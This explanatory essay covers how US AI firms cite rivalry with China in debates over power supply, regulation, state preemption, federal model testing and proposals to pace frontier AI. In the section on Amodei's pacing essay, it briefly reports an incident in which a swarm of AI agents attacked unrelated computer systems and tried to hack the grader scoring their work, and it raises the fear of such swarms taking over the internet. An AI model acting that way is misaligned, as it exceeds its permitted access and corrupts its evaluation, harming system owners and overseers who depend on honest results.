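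OpenAI made the most detailed request. In October 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office about an "electron gap" with China. He wrote that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. He proposed a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. To reach it, he asked Washington, among other measures, to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, offer grants and loans to makers of grid equipment, stockpile copper and other materials, shorten environmental reviews, and let simple AI projects "skip the line" for a grid connection.

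A month earlier, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had also asked for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. The company wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which can put some buyers ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to AI sites first.

### China's lead in generating capacity

Official figures for 2025 show an even wider gap than the one Lehane described. China ended the year with 3,890 GW of generating capacity, 16.1 percent more than a year before, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), which implies a net gain of about 540 GW. The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, the federal Energy Information Administration reported in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China therefore added about ten times as much capacity as the United States,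 up from eight times in 2024.

(Lehane's letter garbles one number. It presents the American 51 GW as 12 percent of the world's growth, which is impossible if China alone added 429 GW. The 51 GW is 12 percent of China's growth, as OpenAI correctly wrote in its public summary, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025).)

American developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, which would bring the country close to OpenAI's target, but they rarely finish everything they plan. In August 2025 they expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), and they fell 11 GW short. If they complete the same share in 2026, they will add about 71 GW. The 86 GW includes 24 GW of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. Operators had installed 8.3 GW of these batteries by the end of June, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity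 averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026).

China's figure should be discounted more heavily because about 80 percent of the capacity it added in 2025 was wind and solar, which produce much less than their full capacity over a year. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity but only 22 percent of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). China also has far more people and factories to supply. When its electricity use reached a record in 2025, an official of the China Electricity Council told S&P Global, without mentioning data centers, that the growth reflected the country's status as a "manufacturing and population powerhouse."

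### Whether electricity or chips hold each country back

By a rough calculation, Chinese AI could use little of this power. CoreWeave told the Senate that it ran more than 250,000 AI chips on about 360 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, one gigawatt runs about 700,000 chips.

China used a little over 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025. If wind and solar supplied 22 percent of it, they produced about 250 GW on average, or 14 percent of their capacity. At that rate, the 434 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2025 would supply about 60 GW on average. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the new panels ran for only part of the year. Sixty gigawatts is enough to run more than 40 million chips. The ten Chinese companies that Washington licensed to buy H200s could have bought a million at most, and about every nine days China adds enough wind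 and solar to run that many.

China has enough electricity but not enough chips, and Anthropic makes the same argument when it defends export controls. Abundant power helps a little, because a company can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Lisa Su told the senators that a country can "get a lot done" without the best chips. But Huawei cannot make enough of the extra chips this would require.

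American companies can buy the best chips but have more trouble getting the electricity to run them. Intrator cited an Energy Department report that estimated data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and projected they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The country consumes roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 460 GW. If total consumption stayed at that level, data centers would go from using 20 GW to between 31 and 55 GW, which would require adding 2 to 7 GW of constant power every year.

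The United States added 38 GW of generating capacity in 2025, excluding batteries. If the new plants run at a third of capacity, they will supply about 13 GW on average. Data centers would need between a sixth and a little over half of that, before accounting for old plants that closed and demand from other customers. The upper end would seriously strain the power supply. At the lower end, the country as a whole has enough power, but it is difficult to get it to a particular site on time.

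Most of the executives' evidence is about that second difficulty. Lehane wrote that buyers often wait more than two years for critical grid equipment, and that one Midwestern transmission line took 13 years to complete. OpenAI also asked for help buying chips, so power is not the only constraint.

### From a power gap to permits and subsidies

America's need for power depends on American demand. If China stopped building power plants tomorrow, a data center in Texas would need just as much electricity, and Microsoft would wait just as long for its wetlands permit. OpenAI's own target reflects this. Adding 100 GW a year would be less than a fifth of what China added in 2025, so the "electron gap" would remain enormous. Lehane justified the number by what American homes, industry and AI companies would need, which is a sensible way to choose it. The comparison with China makes the request sound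 more urgent but doesn't help decide how large it should be.

China's surplus of power would matter more if China had the chips to use it. If Huawei learned to make good chips in quantity, Chinese companies could put them to work quickly, while American companies would still be waiting for transformers. That is a reason to start building now, since power lines take so long. The electricity argument also conflicts with Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China, because every chip Nvidia sells there makes China's surplus of power more useful for AI.

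Faster permits follow more directly from the problem executives describe than anything else they asked for. Shortening an 18-month wetlands review would help Microsoft whether or not there is a race, and it would also help people who build factories and houses. But regulators and neighbors would have less time to find out what a project might damage. Race language matters most where companies want special treatment. Lehane suggested that agencies consider national security when deciding whether to speed up environmental reviews of AI sites. That would justify putting a data center ahead of a hospital only if the data center affects the contest with China.

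Public money is harder to justify. Lehane said investment in the six announced sites of Stargate, OpenAI's main data center project, would exceed $400 billion over three years. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in one year. With private investment on that scale, a tax credit for data centers would partly pay companies for what they were going to build anyway. It would also increase demand for transformers and electricians, which are already scarce. Subsidizing transformer factories or training electricians makes more sense because it would increase the supply.

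There is a reasonable argument for subsidizing data centers too. If they make the whole country safer, their owners cannot charge everyone who benefits, so they may build too few. To use this argument, a company would have to estimate how many sites it would abandon without the subsidy and how much safer those sites would make the country, and it cannot estimate either from the size of China's grid.

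The comparison with China is also awkward for politicians who dislike renewable energy. At the hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno complained that 90 percent of the country's new generation in 2024 had come from "windmills and solar panels," and asked whether this made America less competitive. China built its lead mostly with wind and solar. In the American plans for 2026, solar, batteries and wind make up 93 percent of new capacity and natural gas about 7 percent. Latitude Media pointed out that OpenAI's target would require investing more heavily in electric technology, an approach China has used for two decades. Matching China in gigawatts will require a large number of solar panels, although gas plants run more steadily.

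### Blaming China for opposition to data centers

By 2026 the companies also faced local opposition to their data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, found that both local groups and national campaigns were growing. Fortune (2026) reported that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP had backed a coalition of 500 groups. Some supporters of the industry responded that China was behind the opposition.

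Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor backing a $100 billion data center in Utah, claimed that national organizations opposing such projects were receiving Chinese money. AI industry groups said they had been tracking a barrage of social media posts from what they believed were bots, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said on television that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda," which he called an attack on America's ability to compete. Neither he nor O'Leary offered conclusive evidence, according to Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration*, and some China hawks and allies of the AI industry criticized the allegations.

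Much of the case rested on a May 2026 report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The report named Chinese state media and foreign billionaires among the sources of influence. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026) used it to argue that actors aligned with the Chinese Communist Party were coordinating efforts behind the scenes. O'Leary used one of the report's graphics in a video.

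NPR examined the theory in a June story, which Michigan Public published as *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). It reported that OpenAI had just banned a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts against data centers. Beyond that, NPR's reporters found the evidence for a coordinated campaign "thin." Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed the opposition on several platforms for a year without seeing organized or large-scale foreign influence, according to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

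Better evidence came in August, when X announced that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). About 200 of them had posted in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. OpenAI and X both have an interest in the subject, since OpenAI needs data centers and X shares an owner with the AI developer xAI. But they can also see account records that outsiders cannot, and their claims were much more modest than O'Leary's.

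It is therefore reasonable to believe that some Chinese accounts have tried to stir up opposition to American data centers. Showing that they caused it would require evidence that many Americans saw the posts and changed their minds, and supporting O'Leary's claim would require records of payments, but neither has appeared. Experts who spoke to Fortune described the opposition as organic.

The Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video, with a hammer and sickle, mocking the idea that China was paying it. It also sued on behalf of five residents of the county where O'Leary wants to build, who say that nobody consulted them adequately. A court can rule on that claim without deciding whether Chinese bots are posting against data centers. Microsoft handled a similar problem differently in Wisconsin. Smith said the company had asked regulators there to raise its own electricity rates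 so that its neighbors would not have to pay for grid improvements.

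## Competition with China as an argument against regulation

American AI executives also cite China when they want governments to leave them alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Regulation slows American AI companies.
2. Chinese companies face no comparable burden.
3. The American lead is so small that even a short delay could forfeit it.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

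If all four are true, almost any rule is a mistake, whatever its purpose. Technology companies were using the argument years before ChatGPT existed.

### From facial recognition to frontier models

Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat." He said that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed. Facebook shut down its facial recognition system in 2021.

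In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, described Chinese global dominance as "the single greatest risk of AI." According to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, he has also said that policymakers in Washington who favor regulation start talking about beating the Chinese once he mentions China. Andreessen may overestimate how persuasive he is, but his firm was willing to spend money on the argument.

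Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in 2024 against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that encouraged Californians to contact their legislators and carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. Because his objection was not about China, the veto is weak evidence that the warning worked.

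The warning also didn't account for SB 1047's requirement that developers protect their models against theft, which would have made it harder for China to catch up by stealing them.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In March 2025 the White House was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page submission, signed by Chris Lehane, which warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI had used it to support every policy proposal. (Most of the mentions are abbreviations, "PRC" or "CCP.")

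OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies. Companies that joined would share information about risks and capabilities in return for protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of such a law, although Newsom had already vetoed it. The company argued that China benefited from "regulatory arbitrage" because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

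OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted work without permission, under the fair use doctrine. It was facing copyright suits at the time. If Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American companies lost fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over."

OpenAI's prediction is much too confident. The company thought China probably had access to the same data already, and American copyright law cannot change that, so the law's effect on the race depends on how much American companies would have to pay for their data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. That is less than 2 percent of the $80 billion Microsoft was spending on AI infrastructure in a year, and Anthropic went on releasing frontier models. A rule requiring a license for every work could cost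 far more, though, and negotiating with millions of copyright holders would take time. OpenAI would have had a reasonable case if it had estimated the cost and the delay.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The Action Plan, published in July, discouraged state regulation of AI but did not mention copyright. President Trump took OpenAI's side on copyright in a speech the same day, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learned from and that China did not do so.

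### Advertisements and elections

Meta has paid a group called the American Edge Project to make this argument to the public. Responsible Statecraft put Meta's contribution at more than $85 million and reported that the group called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. In 2025 the group ran advertisements on Facebook and television urging Americans to "protect America's competitive edge." Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead."

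Leading the Future, a super PAC, took the argument into elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group launched in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." The group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of that year, according to NOTUS. Citation Needed, which tracks such spending, says the main goal of the group's Republican affiliate is federal rules that would override stronger state ones.

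By June 2026, groups on the industry's side had spent $22 million on the year's elections, and groups that favor safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has funded Public First Action, one of the groups that favor safety rules. Fortune found that AI companies had gotten very little in return across 35 elections.

The two sides had fought over the same seat only once, in a New York congressional primary. Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's AI safety law, lost that race, but a critic of Leading the Future quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the group was responsible for his defeat. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps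 $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had $31 million in reserve that July.

### The fight over state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, ordering the Justice Department in December to set up a task force to challenge them in court. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the only state law the order named was Colorado's, which is meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about people.

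Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination based on race and sex, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. That argument does not depend on competition with China. The suit led to a court order pausing enforcement, and Colorado legislators introduced a bill to remove the law's requirements for bias audits and disclosure, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

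ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states kept regulating AI. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

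The sponsors revised it for seven weeks, then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override fewer state laws. According to Capitol Releases, the largest developers would have to publish their safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state laws but also require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*)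 expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard is possible.

Appeals to competition with China have not been enough to persuade Congress to override state laws. One reason may be that politicians use them to support many different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* describes Republicans citing the race to support coal power and Democrats citing it to oppose chip sales. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried in January 2026 that the phrase had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it "to unlock" other policies, including the override of state laws. He said Congress should judge those policies on their own merits.

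### The delayed federal order

The argument worked better on the president. On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release. The government had drafted it after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, Trump called off the signing. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

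*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each called Trump to oppose the order. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary system would become a licensing regime in practice, slow down releases and give China the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the government most wanted to test, had indicated that they supported the order.

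Twelve days later Trump signed the order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the section on this access authorizes mandatory licensing. The leaked draft had the same disclaimer, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. Press reports had described the draft's window as up to 90 days before release, so the calls may have shortened it. But the final order counts back from the date a developer shares the model with partners, so the two figures may not be comparable.

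A voluntary program cannot slow down a company that declines to join, so Sacks's objection depends on the risk that it will lead to a mandatory one. That concern is legitimate. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledged that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one.

But companies already faced government interference without the order. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. A published procedure could have burdened companies less than unpredictable decisions like these.

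### The rules Chinese companies face

China regulates its AI companies. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The government's Interim Measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, generally require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

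Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with a mark that users can see and another hidden in the file's data.

These rules can delay a product's release. The internet company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after regulators approved it. Baidu may have needed some of those five months to improve the product anyway.

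Beijing can also punish companies in ways American executives do not have to fear. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in 2020, the government stopped his financial company's $37 billion share offering. The crackdown that followed wiped out $2 trillion of the technology sector's value, according to *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), an opinion piece in Jacobin.

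American executives could fairly argue something narrower, that China's rules do less to slow work at the frontier than SB 1047 would have done. The Interim Measures do not apply to research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, and the tests mostly cover political content and harm to consumers. A Chinese lab can therefore train a very capable model, and find out whether it can hack, without going through the assessment. SB 1047 would have imposed obligations before training began. This argument would apply to SB 1047 and similar bills, not to regulation in general.

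### How much time safety rules cost

There is little evidence about how long safety rules delay American companies. In its submission, OpenAI complained of 781 state bills but did not estimate how long any of them would delay companies. It did report that federal security approval for AI products takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards. That delay is a serious problem for a company selling to the government, but it does not stop anyone from building a better model.

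The federal order allows a better estimate. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day window would be "a real cost" and questioned whether the government had enough staff to review the models. They cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, the government would be reviewing two models at a time with a 30-day window and six with a 90-day window. If it could review only one at a time, a queue would form and the delays would grow. Executives who worry about testing therefore have good reason to ask Washington to hire more testers.

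If the American lead is six months, a 30-day delay takes up a sixth of it and a 90-day delay takes up half. Both are large fractions, but the delays do not add up from one model to the next, because a company can keep working on the next model while the government tests the last one. If every release comes 30 days late, the company stays 30 days behind its original schedule.

How much those 30 days matter depends on the kind of race. In a race to AGI, a later release makes little difference, because the company already has the model and can use it for its own research. In a race for market share, the company could lose customers to a Chinese rival during the wait, though Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models would also have to wait longer to copy the new one. Rules that slowed training itself, as several executives proposed in September 2026, would reduce the American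 lead more directly.

Experience so far gives little support to the idea that any delay is fatal. Chinese labs stayed within months of the American frontier despite having to get approval for their chatbots. In 2025, California adopted a milder law than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and American companies have continued to release frontier models since it took effect in January 2026. But its requirements are light, and a stricter law could have a larger effect.

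A rule could be worth having even if it did endanger the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule lowers the chance of an AI disaster by two percentage points and raises the chance of permanently losing the lead to China by one. The rule is worthwhile unless losing the lead would be more than twice as bad as the disaster. An executive who says that a rule would hand China victory needs some estimate of both probabilities, and neither OpenAI's submission nor the campaign against SB 1047 offered one. A disaster could also slow the industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that politicians will regulate in a panic if a disaster happens when they have no procedure in place.

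### Fifty different state laws

The industry's complaint about the number of state laws is stronger than its complaint about how strict any one of them is. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, raised the first complaint in their comments on the Action Plan, according to Just Security. If the laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. But if they define a dangerous model differently, or require different audits and reports, the company has to do the same work several times, and a startup may not have the lawyers for that, as OpenAI does.

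State laws also raise a democratic problem. A company usually sells the same model across the country, so a California law can determine what Texans get to use, even though they can't vote in California.

The count of 781 bills exaggerates the problem, since most bills never become law. Congress can also limit the burden on startups. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the act, presented its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork," according to Representative Obernolte's office.

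Conflicting state laws would be wasteful even if China had no AI companies. The obvious remedy is one federal law, but how strict it should be is a separate question. In 2025 OpenAI proposed shielding companies from state safety laws if they joined a voluntary program, which would have left those companies with few binding safety rules. The Senate draft of September 2026 would also have given companies a single national standard, but it would have let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

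## Competition with China in the debate over slowing AI development

American executives had mostly cited competition with China to oppose rules on testing and releasing models. In September 2026, several of them asked for slower development of the models themselves, which would cut into the American lead more directly than those rules would. Some of their employees had already asked for this in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28. In it, more than 1,100 people at AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

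Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Because China might not slow down too, the idea seems to conflict with what executives had told Washington about the race. Amodei answered that the United States could slow down by as much as it was ahead without falling behind.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because models were getting better at helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei feared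 that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now, he wrote, researchers could put the extra time to good use. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
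2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators matter for the rest of the plan because nobody will slow down for long without knowing whether rivals are slowing down too.

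Dario Amodei argues that competition with China limits how far democracies can slow AI development by themselves. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he wrote, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead."

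Amodei also wanted to protect America's lead. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through foreign data centers. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes him as saying that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years." Anthropic had been asking for most of these measures since at least May. The September essay added that America could use its lead to make time for safety work.

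### How much time the lead can buy

If American labs are six months ahead of Chinese labs, slowing down can give them six extra months for safety work before they lose their lead. Suppose they halve their speed while the Chinese labs keep theirs. The Chinese labs would catch up after a year, in which the American labs would have made six months' worth of progress. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer but add no more time for safety work.

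Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in May 2026 Anthropic had estimated the American lead as "at least several months." Export controls might widen the lead to the 12 to 24 months that the company wants by 2028, but Amodei expected swarms to become very dangerous within 6 to 12 months. By these estimates, the lead is probably too small to allow the slowdown he wants, so the plan depends heavily on China slowing down too.

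The Americans can't safely use up their whole lead by slowing down either, because that would create a tight race with China. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage," it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, because so much economic and military value was at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner had similarly argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that the greatest risks would come from a tight race in which each side abandoned caution for fear of the other.

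A slowdown would gain more time if Chinese progress depends on American progress. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that slowing American labs would probably also slow the labs elsewhere that release open models, though it calls this speculation. If Chinese labs fell to three quarters of their normal speed when American labs fell to half, they would need two years to close a six-month gap, and the Americans would gain a full year. But the rest of Amodei's plan would weaken this effect, because he wants to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, which would make their progress less dependent on American progress.

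The same essay points out that American companies could also keep their lead by slowing only their releases. But this would not address Amodei's concern about models that build their successors, because that work happens inside the companies before any release.

### Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Within hours of the essay's publication, Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). This was a change for Musk, who had reportedly called President Trump in May to oppose even a voluntary system for testing models.

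Altman put more emphasis on diplomacy. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, and that he asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. A few days later, he said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026).

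Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the fourth executive usually counted as a supporter. *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, listed Amodei's colleagues at Google's lab among those who had joined the call. Shultz credits the essay with starting a dialogue among Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Amodei. But supporting a slower pace does not commit any of them to Amodei's export controls or to a particular speed.

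### Washington turns the race argument on the executives

Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking on stage. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

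House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported his remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Amodei wanted companies to keep training models, and he had limited his proposed slowdown to protect the American lead, so Johnson was answering a proposal that Amodei had not made. Trump's reply is harder to dismiss. Many American policymakers see the contest as a race to AGI, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and giving up any of the lead in such a race is very risky. Amodei largely shares that view, since he thinks that China could dominate democracies militarily if it had the better AI. Unlike Trump, he thinks America could also lose by building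 AI it cannot control.

David Sacks questioned the executives' motives. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," he wrote, calling the proposal regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to protect themselves from competitors. Axios reported in December that he had made the same charge against Amodei's November plan.

Some evidence supports Sacks's suspicion. The essay appeared the day after news broke that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Global Times also lists Anthropic's deals for more computing power, including a commitment to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. Large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones, and a speed limit could help whichever company is ahead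 when it takes effect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. He asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a good question about who should set limits on the pace of AI development, but it is not an objection to limits. Amodei had partly answered it by asking governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The evaluators would also inspect Anthropic, and slower development would cost it sales. This does not show that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a company interested only in keeping competitors out would have little reason to let outsiders inspect its training.

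### Amodei's answer in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who had earlier asked companies to coordinate, called for a law instead. He proposed that it cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over the whole job of building better AI. He suggested, for example, making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

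These waits would set American labs back more than the release delays that executives had opposed earlier in the year, because waiting to use a model for research also delays later models, and the delays add up. If Chinese labs did not wait, three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The United States could therefore try the speed limit alone for a generation or two of models, but after that it would need a larger lead or an agreement.

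Amodei again rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's strategy of being the leading company, which gives it more influence over how others behave, speeds up the field. He said Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

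By December his position on a pause sounded less absolute. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, but still warned against an American delay that China did not join. The two statements are compatible if he thinks that nobody can yet verify such a freeze. In that case, better verification could change what he considers possible, but a larger American lead would not.

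### The Chinese response

The Chinese government rejected the essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI." Stan notes that this was an odd reading, because the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. That same weekend, Trump rejected the essay's main proposal.

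A Global Times editorial called the plan a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought the talk of danger was good for business. He said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide national security and the future of civilization.

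Xiang described the plan accurately, but the plan is not contradictory, because a country can restrict exports to a rival and still sign agreements with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. The practical difficulty is finding something to offer China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what safety cooperation would look like while Washington is also restricting China's access to compute.

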